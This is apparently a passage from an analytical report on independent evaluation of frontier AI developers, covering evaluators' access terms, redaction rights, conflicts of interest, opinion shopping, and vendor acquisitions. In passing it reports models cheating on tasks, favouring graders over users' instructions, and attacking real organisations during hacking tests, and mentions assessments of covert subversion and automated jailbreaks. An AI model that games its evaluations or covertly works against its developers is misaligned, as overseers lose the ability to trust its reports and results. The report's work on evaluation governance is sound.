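| Staff interviews | The general right to redact applies | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
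| Disclosing a refusal | METR may say that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain the effect of redactions |

The four claims Apollo will assess all concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can also report which of these questions it was unable to assess. But it has no general permission to investigate other problems its staff might notice, such as one with biological safeguards.

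METR's agreement with OpenAI is also narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and examine records of the model's behaviour. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its internal monitoring a second time.

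METR had the same funding, expertise and reputation when it negotiated its two agreements, so its finances can't explain why it got broad access at one developer and access to a single training run at the other. OpenAI describes the work as a first phase and may widen it later, but for now the developer's preferences seem to have mattered more than the evaluator's dependence on fees.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This could make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about OpenAI.

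Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests is the shortest assignment with a known length. Donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. If donors influence its work at OpenAI at all, they could make it harsher on OpenAI as easily as more lenient.

Losing the veto reduced Anthropic's control less than it might seem. Anthropic never used its veto over METR's October review, and in November it used its right to redact to remove most of the key evidence. Redaction can make a veto unnecessary, because readers may not believe a conclusion they can't check.

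Apollo's agreement deals with this problem by ruling out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good principle, but Apollo would find it hard to enforce because embarrassing evidence is often confidential too, so OpenAI could usually give an acceptable reason for removing it. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is probably more useful, because Apollo can exercise it without proving anything about OpenAI's motives.

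The rule on staff interviews could matter even more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, and no document records the decision. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee can be mistaken or speak loosely. But it also restricts reporting on undocumented problems, which an evaluator working inside the company is best placed to discover.

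### How the terms compare with evaluators' own minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of 12 organisations. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. It published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. In the letter, the Forum asks for independence, several evaluators with different expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation and employee-level access.

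The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to meeting this condition. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's access to internal tools and systems is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. OpenAI's agreements do not meet the condition, because OpenAI selects the materials for each assessment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

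The letter also rules out any payment that depends on the findings. OpenAI's general policy meets this condition, and METR takes no fees. But a developer's goodwill could benefit an evaluator in ways this rule doesn't cover. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an evaluator's owners could gain far more from such an offer than from the fee for one assessment.

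Accenture clearly fails another of the letter's tests, that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Under a 2025 partnership, Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Anthropic's Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic says the partnership covers finance, health care and the public sector. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a commercial interest in a second developer.

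This test would also benefit nonprofits such as Transluce, because it would exclude large consultancies that compete with them for evaluation work. That doesn't make it a bad rule, because the conflict of interest it addresses is familiar from auditing, where firms have long sold consulting to the companies they audit.

Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily passes the financial test because it has many other clients, but Faculty's evaluation team may not if most of its work comes from Anthropic. METR passes the financial test but might have trouble with the operational one, because it relies on free access to developers' models for much of its research.

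Neither agreement in the table clearly meets the letter's terms on publication. The letter allows only a time-limited redaction process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's right to redact anything not already public is much broader. Apollo's terms are closer to the letter, although "confidential information" can still cover a lot.

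The condition on retaliation is that evaluators be protected from lawsuits and keep their funding even after an unflattering report. But a developer can punish an evaluator on a four-month contract without suing, by declining to offer another. Only an evaluator with money from elsewhere is well protected against this, and even METR could lose its access.

Recusal rules, which keep people with conflicts of interest off an assessment, depend heavily on the evaluator. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's policy bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer, or if they or their spouse or dependents have a significant financial interest in it.

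AEF-1's checklist asks whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who have just left a developer or may be about to join one. One METR contributor to the report on four developers had recently left OpenAI, and METR's completed checklist did not mention it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

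METR also truthfully answered "No" to the employment question for its November assessment of Anthropic, even though one member of its team had been discussing a job there. Readers learned about the conflict only because METR disclosed more than the checklist required, which another evaluator might not do.

AEF-1 is similarly weak on ties to competitors. It says the developer under assessment must not control the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman notes it doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. American heart associations have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

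### Why a ban on working at two developers would raise dependence

Banning evaluators from working at two developers at once would protect the developers' secrets, but it would also remove some of the other business that makes an evaluator willing to report bad news.

Suppose a vendor earns $2 million in quasi-rents from each of four developers and another $2 million from customers outside the industry, so each developer accounts for 20% of the total. Under the earlier reporting example's assumptions, an honest adverse report has an expected cost of $600,000 and suppressing it has an expected cost of $800,000, so the vendor does better by reporting honestly. If a ban leaves the vendor with only one developer, that developer's share rises to 50%. The expected cost of honesty is still $600,000, but the expected cost of suppression falls to $200,000 because the vendor has much less other business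 to lose.

The effect would be smaller if the vendor could move from one developer to the next. With four-month assignments, it could work at three developers a year, and the hope of future contracts would give it a reason to protect its reputation. A long waiting period between developers would remove most of this benefit. It could also leave the vendor without income for months after a client dropped it, so the vendor would be much more afraid of losing that client.

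A ban might raise fees, since developers would have to compete for the few qualified evaluators. But a vendor that earns a high fee from its only embedded client has even more to lose by upsetting it.

The public would also lose comparisons between developers. An evaluator that has worked inside two companies can notice that one monitors its AI agents much less closely than the other. An evaluator that sees only one company can't as easily tell whether a weakness is unusual. Readers, in turn, can't easily tell whether a highly critical report reflects a bad developer or a strict evaluator.

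If a ban applied only to individuals and not to the whole organisation, METR could send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. A small evaluator with a single team would in practice have to choose one company. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR a month after Anthropic had opened its offices to METR's team, so neither company seems to have insisted on a ban that covers the whole organisation.

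### Which restrictions trade secrets can justify

Developers have good reason to worry about what embedded evaluators might take with them. The evaluators may see source code, training data, unreleased models and the results of expensive experiments. A single sentence about which method worked could save a rival months of research. Even an honest evaluator can't forget it when later advising or working for another developer, and the first developer would struggle to prove that anything had leaked.

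Evaluators are also targets for thieves, and most have far smaller security teams than the developers. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. A similar attack on an evaluator that held a developer's training methods could do much more damage.

Secrecy can also improve safety. If other developers are less careful, publishing information that speeds up their research could increase the risk that the evaluator was there to assess. Without reliable protection for their secrets, developers might also refuse to let evaluators in, since no law required either company to make these agreements.

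This argument justifies strict rules for handling information. Evaluators can work on the developer's computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and keep sensitive files there. An evaluator can assign different people to competing developers and require a waiting period before anyone switches from one developer to another. The developer can remove specific technical details from a report before publication.

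The need to protect trade secrets does not justify letting a developer approve the whole report. A conclusion such as "the monitoring is too weak to support the company's claim" needn't contain any. Anthropic explains its right to approve new firms' reports partly by the firms' inexperience with its models, which is a concern about accuracy. It could address that concern by commenting on a draft and letting the evaluator decide what to change.

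The case for having employees watch the evaluators is weak too. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file but not from remembering what they read. The observer could also make other employees less willing to talk openly, which would defeat one of the main purposes of working inside the company.

The hardest cases arise when confidential information is also evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. METR's measurements of how quickly Anthropic improves its models are an example, because they would interest both a regulator and a competitor.

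In such cases, someone who has seen the hidden material can at least tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable. METR did this in 2025, when it compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. Its opinion is less credible if it also depends on Anthropic for access, so a second reviewer with no stake in future assessments would be better. Redactions could also expire. AI research moves fast, so a method worth hiding today may be common knowledge in a year, and the developer could then release the evidence without giving much away.

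## Whether developers replace evaluators that report bad news

Opinion shopping means choosing or replacing an assessor to get a more favourable report. A developer that can hire a more lenient assessor next time doesn't need to redact a report. Opinion shopping differs from ordinary purchasing only in its motive. Dropping a tester for sloppy work is ordinary purchasing, and so is hiring a biology lab because the current cybersecurity testers know no biology. A developer that commissions three reports and publishes only the mildest is opinion shopping, while one that commissions a single report and keeps it private is withholding a finding without seeking a second opinion.

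### How to detect opinion shopping

The obvious test is to compare a company's audit reports before and after it changes auditors. Accounting researchers who did this found that companies were more likely to change auditors after a bad report, but the new auditors' reports were not noticeably better, so shopping for a better report seemed not to work.

Clive Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that this is the wrong comparison. A company in trouble will often get another bad report whatever it does, so the right comparison is with the report it would have received if it had made the opposite decision. Nobody can observe that report, but a researcher can estimate how likely it was to be bad. Lennox did this for British listed companies in three steps:

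1. Estimate how the chance of an unfavourable report depends on a company's finances, its previous report and whether it has just changed auditors.
2. Use the estimates to calculate two chances for each company, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches.
3. Check whether companies tend to choose the option with the lower chance.

Suppose a struggling company has a 70% chance of a bad report if it keeps its auditor and a 50% chance if it switches. If it switches and still gets a bad report, a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit, although switching reduced the company's risk by 20 percentage points. Another company has a 20% chance of a bad report if it keeps its auditor and a 35% chance if it switches, so it stays. Staying for that reason can also be opinion shopping.

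Lennox found that the companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decisions about changing auditors, which suggests that they successfully shopped for favourable ones. But the estimates can be wrong if researchers can't observe the reasons for a decision, such as when managers know that the company's finances are about to improve, or when an auditor resigns because it distrusts the client.

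Researchers can't yet repeat the study for AI evaluation, because evaluators have published too few comparable reports and have no standard verdict. But Lennox's reasoning still helps interpret what developers do. A developer that rehires an evaluator after bad news may tolerate criticism, or it may expect every alternative to be harsher.

### How honest reports can mislead when the developer picks one

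Opinion shopping can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that half of all models have a serious flaw, that an evaluator misses the flaw 30% of the time, and that evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there. If the developer of a flawed model commissions one report, it has a 30% chance of a clean one. If it commissions three independent reports, the chance that at least one is clean is

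1 − 0.7³ = 66%

| What the reader sees | Chance that the model is flawed |
|---|---|
| A clean report, the only one commissioned | 23% |
| One clean report, chosen from three | 40% |
| Three clean reports, all published | 3% |

A reader who doesn't know how many reports the developer commissioned can't tell the first two rows apart. But three evaluators are far better than one if the developer publishes all their reports.

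*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009), models this problem for credit ratings. In the model, each agency gives its honest but imperfect opinion, the issuer chooses which ratings to publish, and investors fail to allow for that choice. Published ratings are then too high on average. The problem is worse for complex securities because agencies disagree more about them, which gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to choose from. In AI evaluation, developers should therefore benefit least from shopping for a multiple-choice test of virology and most from shopping for a judgment about whether a model schemes.

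*The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that can also be dishonest. An agency can inflate a rating to win the sale, the issuer buys only the ratings it likes, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition between agencies can make matters worse in this model, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can try another. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting and the agencies have little reputation to lose.

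A developer can shop for opinions only if at least two evaluators can do the same job. AI developers have had less room to do this than bond issuers, because they often hire evaluators to answer different questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, the planning of laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity, and a mild report on cybersecurity can't replace a harsh one on scheming.

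### Which evaluators came back

System cards and evaluators' reports show which outside evaluators worked on successive models. The lists below are minimums, since evaluators may also have done undisclosed work.

| Developer | Model | Evaluators known to have worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (April 2025) | METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, US and UK institutes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio |
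| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Apollo Research, SecureBio |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR, UK institute |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Apollo Research |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research, UK institute |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK institute |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK institute, METR (risk report only), Apollo Research (no formal assessment) |
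| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | Irregular |

Google is also a client of Irregular, and Apollo has contributed to one Meta system card, but single appearances like these can't show whether an evaluator left or returned.

OpenAI and Anthropic worked again with evaluators that had reported bad news. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and four months later it was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR caught o3 cheating and then tested GPT-5. METR also criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic later let METR review another report and work inside the company.

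METR is not listed as an evaluator of GPT-5.5, but it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol two months later. METR's report (2026) that the model cheated frequently needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team, which approved it. That summer, OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI then chose METR for an embedded assessment in November.

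METR has also told readers about OpenAI's edits without losing access. In a footnote to its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The change did not affect METR's conclusions. METR published the review on October 23 and received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 12 days later.

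Apollo had a similar experience with OpenAI. According to Apollo Research, their earlier joint work showed that as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI hired Apollo again for the four-month assessment. However, a developer is less likely to resent results it helped produce than results from outsiders.

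These cases are encouraging but few. In five of them, an evaluator clearly returned after bad news: Apollo after Claude Opus 4, and METR after o3, GPT-5.6 Sol, the Hugging Face investigation and the May review of Anthropic. If the chance of being dropped were 30% each time, the risk added by an honest adverse report in the earlier reporting example, there would still be about a 17% chance of seeing all five returns (0.7⁵). If it were 10%, there would be a 59% chance. Five returns therefore make a very high risk of dismissal unlikely, but are too few to distinguish a small risk from a moderate one.

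Four of the five examples also concern METR, which takes no fees and is unusually well known. A developer would attract attention if it dropped METR, but it could drop a small vendor after one harsh private report without anyone outside noticing, and that vendor might never have appeared in a system card. So the evaluators that are easiest to study are probably the ones developers are least likely to drop.

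### Irregular's mistake and OpenAI's response

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had a good reason to reconsider using Irregular, a vendor that had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. As a result, models with lowered safeguards attacked real organisations while trying to complete simulated hacking exercises.

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its models had breached three companies and that the earliest incidents dated from April. Meta disclosed its case on August 6. The article also counts the Hugging Face break-in among the incidents, but OpenAI says it was separate.

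OpenAI decided to keep working with Irregular. In a statement on August 4, OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular had reported the problem on July 29, paused the evaluations and begun to fix its systems. OpenAI planned to contribute to Irregular's white paper on running such tests safely and said it looked forward to "continuing our partnership together". It also promised to review its own approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope and handles requests for lowered safeguards.

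This was a statement of intent, made six days after OpenAI learned of the problem and before Irregular had finished its audit. It doesn't show whether Irregular later received as much work as before. OpenAI was just as polite about the UK AI Security Institute, which had reported its own incidents a day earlier and doesn't depend on OpenAI's fees. Anthropic's and Meta's decisions about Irregular are less clear.

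If a developer had dropped Irregular over its security failure, that would not have been evidence of opinion shopping, because a careful customer might well have looked for another supplier. The episode is still informative about switching, because OpenAI said it would stay even though it had an excuse to leave that nobody would have questioned.

Outsiders can't easily judge why a developer dropped a vendor. Suppose a vendor makes a security mistake in the same month that it gives a developer a harsh private report. The developer could drop the vendor and truthfully cite the mistake. To judge whether the report also influenced the decision, outsiders would have to know how the developer treated other vendors that made similar mistakes but gave milder reports.

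### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about six weeks before it announced METR's embedded assessment. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

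OpenAI's public accusation was less specific. It told CBS News that the three researchers had broken company procedures for handling sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The claim that the dismissals were linked to METR comes mainly from Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for communicating with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the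 dismissals to METR or to the investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny wrongdoing in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was working on it. Even by their own account, only Korbak's dismissal concerned METR. They say Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They say Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

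Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing its work with METR, but OpenAI did not end it. Mowshowitz describes the November announcement as four signed agreements, although OpenAI said only that it "intend[ed]" to carry out two assessments with METR. METR got narrower access than Altman had promised in September, but so did the other three evaluators, which makes it hard to attribute the narrower access to the dispute over Korbak.

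OpenAI chose the same evaluator again, so the case doesn't fit opinion shopping. But it points to another way a developer could end up with milder reports. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to explain what the documents leave out. If those employees think a conversation could cost them their jobs, they will say less, whether or not OpenAI intended that. A study of switching would not detect the change, because the system card would still name the same evaluator.

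There is little evidence yet that this has happened. The letter says former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but its writers have an obvious interest in the dispute. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for employee discussions and resolving disputes. Clear rules could make staff more willing to talk, although Apollo's agreement limits what it can publish from those conversations.

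### Why a missing name doesn't prove dismissal

An evaluator can disappear from a system card for many reasons that have nothing to do with its last report:

- It had no staff available. OpenAI gave this as one reason for METR's absence from GPT-5.5.
- It turned the work down or reached no conclusion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.
- It moved to a different kind of work. At Anthropic, METR reviews risk reports and internal practices, which may not appear in a model's system card.
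- The model was a small update that needed less testing.
- It changed its name. A reader who searched later cards for Pattern Labs would miss Irregular.

Continuing to name an evaluator in the card can also be misleading, because a developer could keep a critical evaluator but cut its testing time from three weeks to one, or ask it about a narrower risk. The developer would then get much of the benefit of replacing the evaluator without the bad publicity.

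American rules for listed companies offer a better way to find out whether developers replace evaluators that report bad news. A company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days, say whether the two disagreed about the accounts, and file a letter in which the old auditor says whether it agrees with that description. The company must also disclose certain discussions it had with the new auditor before hiring it, including any advice about what opinion it might give. AI developers could publish a similar notice when they stop using an evaluator, and evaluators could insist on the right to reply, since confidentiality agreements may otherwise prevent them from explaining what happened.

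### What switching costs a developer

Changing evaluators is also difficult for developers. A new vendor has to pass security checks, learn how the developer's systems work and build suitable tests. If that takes three months and the developer releases a model every two months, at least one model will go out without that vendor's test. Switching also makes models harder to compare. METR has measured many models with similar tasks, so a new evaluator with different tasks could not show as easily whether the latest model was more capable or more dangerous than its predecessors.

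Few vendors work in each specialty, and developers often share them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all using Irregular when its test environment failed, which The Next Web called a single point of failure. A replacement might not have been safer. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the red-teaming company Gray Swan, had a commercial reason to criticise Irregular, but he told Semafor that the industry probably needs new best practices (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

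Developers also get public credit for using several evaluators. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing. A company that dropped a respected critic could lose some of that credit.

These costs give vendors some protection. In the reporting example, if they reduced the added chance of losing a client after an adverse report from 30% to 20%, the vendor could afford to be honest with a client that provided up to 33% of its quasi-rents, compared with 25% before. But they mainly protect vendors from being replaced. A developer that can't find a milder evaluator can still use its own staff or publish no outside test of that risk, and neither requires it to train a new vendor. With so few vendors, an unwelcome evaluator is probably more likely to have its work reduced in scope than to be replaced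 by a competitor.

That could change as Accenture and others enter the field. With more vendors, testing would be easier to obtain and a single failure like Irregular's would be less disruptive. Developers would also have more opinions to choose from, so it would be more important for them to disclose every evaluation they commission, including the ones they don't publish.

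## How developers' purchases steer what vendors study and build

Developers also influence which tests are available to them. A developer's safety policy names certain risks, and its staff have to measure them. OpenAI's job notice *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* describes a team that tracks what models can do and keeps safeguards ready for extreme threats. When such a team buys outside tests, the vendor hires specialists and builds software for the risks on the developer's list. Questions that nobody pays to study get fewer researchers and worse tools, so they become harder to answer later.

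Early purchases can steer a vendor for years. Suppose a vendor already has a library of hacking challenges and can build another cybersecurity test for $200,000. Its first test of whether a chatbot worsens users' delusions would cost $600,000, because it would have to hire psychologists. If a developer values both tests equally and offers $500,000 for either, the vendor will choose the cybersecurity test, because it would earn $300,000 on that test and lose $100,000 on the other.

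Developers' purchases can narrow the range of tests on offer in two ways. A vendor may give up its own research questions to suit a customer. A developer may also choose vendors that already study what it wants, which helps them grow faster than others without changing their research.

### Irregular's growth in cybersecurity

Irregular built its business around security problems that AI companies couldn't solve themselves. It had 25 employees when it announced itself in September 2025, Calcalist reported in *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. The founders told Calcalist that its revenue came from the largest labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information reported that developers hired Irregular to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent this.

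Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* described the work as "not about governance or theory". The company had written a white paper with Anthropic on protecting models and data while a model is running, and a paper with the research organisation RAND on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers have a commercial interest in both subjects. The public also has an interest, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

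Later job notices from Irregular suggest the same thing. *Cyber Researcher* (2026) describes a job expanding the number, quality and variety of the company's hacking challenges, and another notice lists delivering research to customers among an engineer's duties. But Irregular's *Technical Policy Researcher* describes a policy job that covers how a model could cause harm, which requests it should refuse, and principles for governments as well as developers. So Irregular does some theory, although much of it would be useful to its customers.

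Cybersecurity tests changed mainly because models began to solve most of the established ones. Any serious evaluator would then have needed harder tests, whoever its customers were. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* recounts that early tests used multiple-choice questions and later ones borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a newer product in which models attack real systems where nobody has planted a flaw or hinted where to look.

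*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular traced breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue with its test environment. Omer Nevo of Irregular told Globes that the company had kept all its clients, who wanted it to lead joint research on how to run such tests. By September 2026, Irregular had 50 employees, twice as many as a year earlier. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times the previous figure, according to *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (Globes, 2026).

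### Vendors whose interests came first

Apollo Research's founders chose to study deception by AI models, and a foundation helped pay for the work. Developers have had more influence on how Apollo studies deception than on the choice of subject. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, and to study how models behave when they suspect a test. It has also examined how scheming risks change during the later stages of training, which requires checkpoints that only a developer can supply. A developer can therefore steer research through access as well as fees, by making some questions much easier to study than others.

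Apollo Research now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Selling it to companies that use AI agents could make Apollo less dependent on frontier developers. But it would also give Apollo another reason to study failures that a monitor can catch, and less reason to study failures that call for slower development or a different training method.

Goodfire also had its own research interests before OpenAI became a customer. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and says its team includes founding members of the interpretability groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Not all of its work has been for AI developers. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes Goodfire's research on models that the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on DNA.

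During 2026, Goodfire's work moved closer to what a frontier developer would need. In February, it published a guide to collecting data from inside a model with a trillion parameters. In September, Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data and methods, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in Ai2's models to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. In November, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would help monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire had already shown publicly that it could do similar work, so this looks more like a developer choosing a suitable vendor than a vendor changing direction for a contract.

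The red-teaming company Gray Swan grew out of university research by its founders, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. In 2023, they and colleagues showed that a program could automatically find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Developers' fees may help explain why automated attacks became a business while other academic work on AI harms did not, but they can't explain why the founders first took up the subject.

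### When the evaluator sells the developer something else

Some companies test the same models they help to train. Scale AI has sold training data to developers such as OpenAI and Cohere while ranking their models on its own leaderboards, whose questions it keeps private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that such a company has an incentive to choose questions that suit its customers' models. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but outsiders then cannot check whether the test is fair.

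The paper also simulated how bias could arise without anyone intending to favour a customer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two new models' responses to 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, but Claude preferred it only 39% of the time.

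The gap shows that the choice of judge can change a ranking. But the experiment had no neutral measure of quality, so only Claude was biased if the two new models were equally good, and only GPT-4o was if the model trained on Claude's answers really was better 61% of the time. Human experts may also favor their own style less than language models do. But a company that uses the same experts to write training data and to grade models could get biased rankings without noticing.

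OpenAI paid for much of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and can see most of the solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on this material. The agreement also kept Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. By then, mathematicians had written questions without knowing which company was paying for them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

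Epoch AI's main purpose is to measure AI progress, so FrontierMath probably did not divert it from its interests. But OpenAI's money helped determine which kind of progress it could measure in such detail. Advanced mathematics is a reasonable scientific choice, and also a subject in which a developer would like to announce a high score.

### Buying the evaluator

A developer has the most control over a vendor's research when it buys the vendor, because it no longer has to rely on contracts for influence. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses find weaknesses in the AI systems they build. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) confirmed the deal but not the price. Investors had valued Promptfoo at $119 million the year before, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security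 Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026).

OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, and to keep developing the free, open-source version. Businesses on Frontier might therefore test their agents more often, but OpenAI will both sell the platform and make the tests they run on it. It would have little reason to prioritise a test that made a competitor's platform look safer.

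When a developer buys a vendor, the vendor's other customers can lose its services as well as its neutrality. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, which made software for monitoring the training of AI models and had already built tools with OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The American Bazaar reported that Neptune's chief executive said the company would wind down its services to outside customers within months. The same could happen with a testing company that several developers share, although Neptune itself was not an evaluator.

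OpenAI considered a much larger acquisition, of Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. They discussed an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly declined to sell and then signed the November agreement, so OpenAI got some of Goodfire's help without owning it.

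The possibility of being bought by a developer can influence a vendor even if no developer ever buys it. If a startup's owners think they have a 2% chance of selling it to a developer for $5 billion, that chance has an expected value of $100 million. This gives them a reason to build tools that fit inside the developer's training system and to avoid a reputation for embarrassing the developer's managers.

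OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be interested in security companies, because it plans to sell cybersecurity services. In October 2026, it was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, and The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* connects the talks to those plans. A developer can buy a tester just for its staff and customers, but the purchase still removes an independent tester from the market.

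### Did purchases or something else set the agenda?

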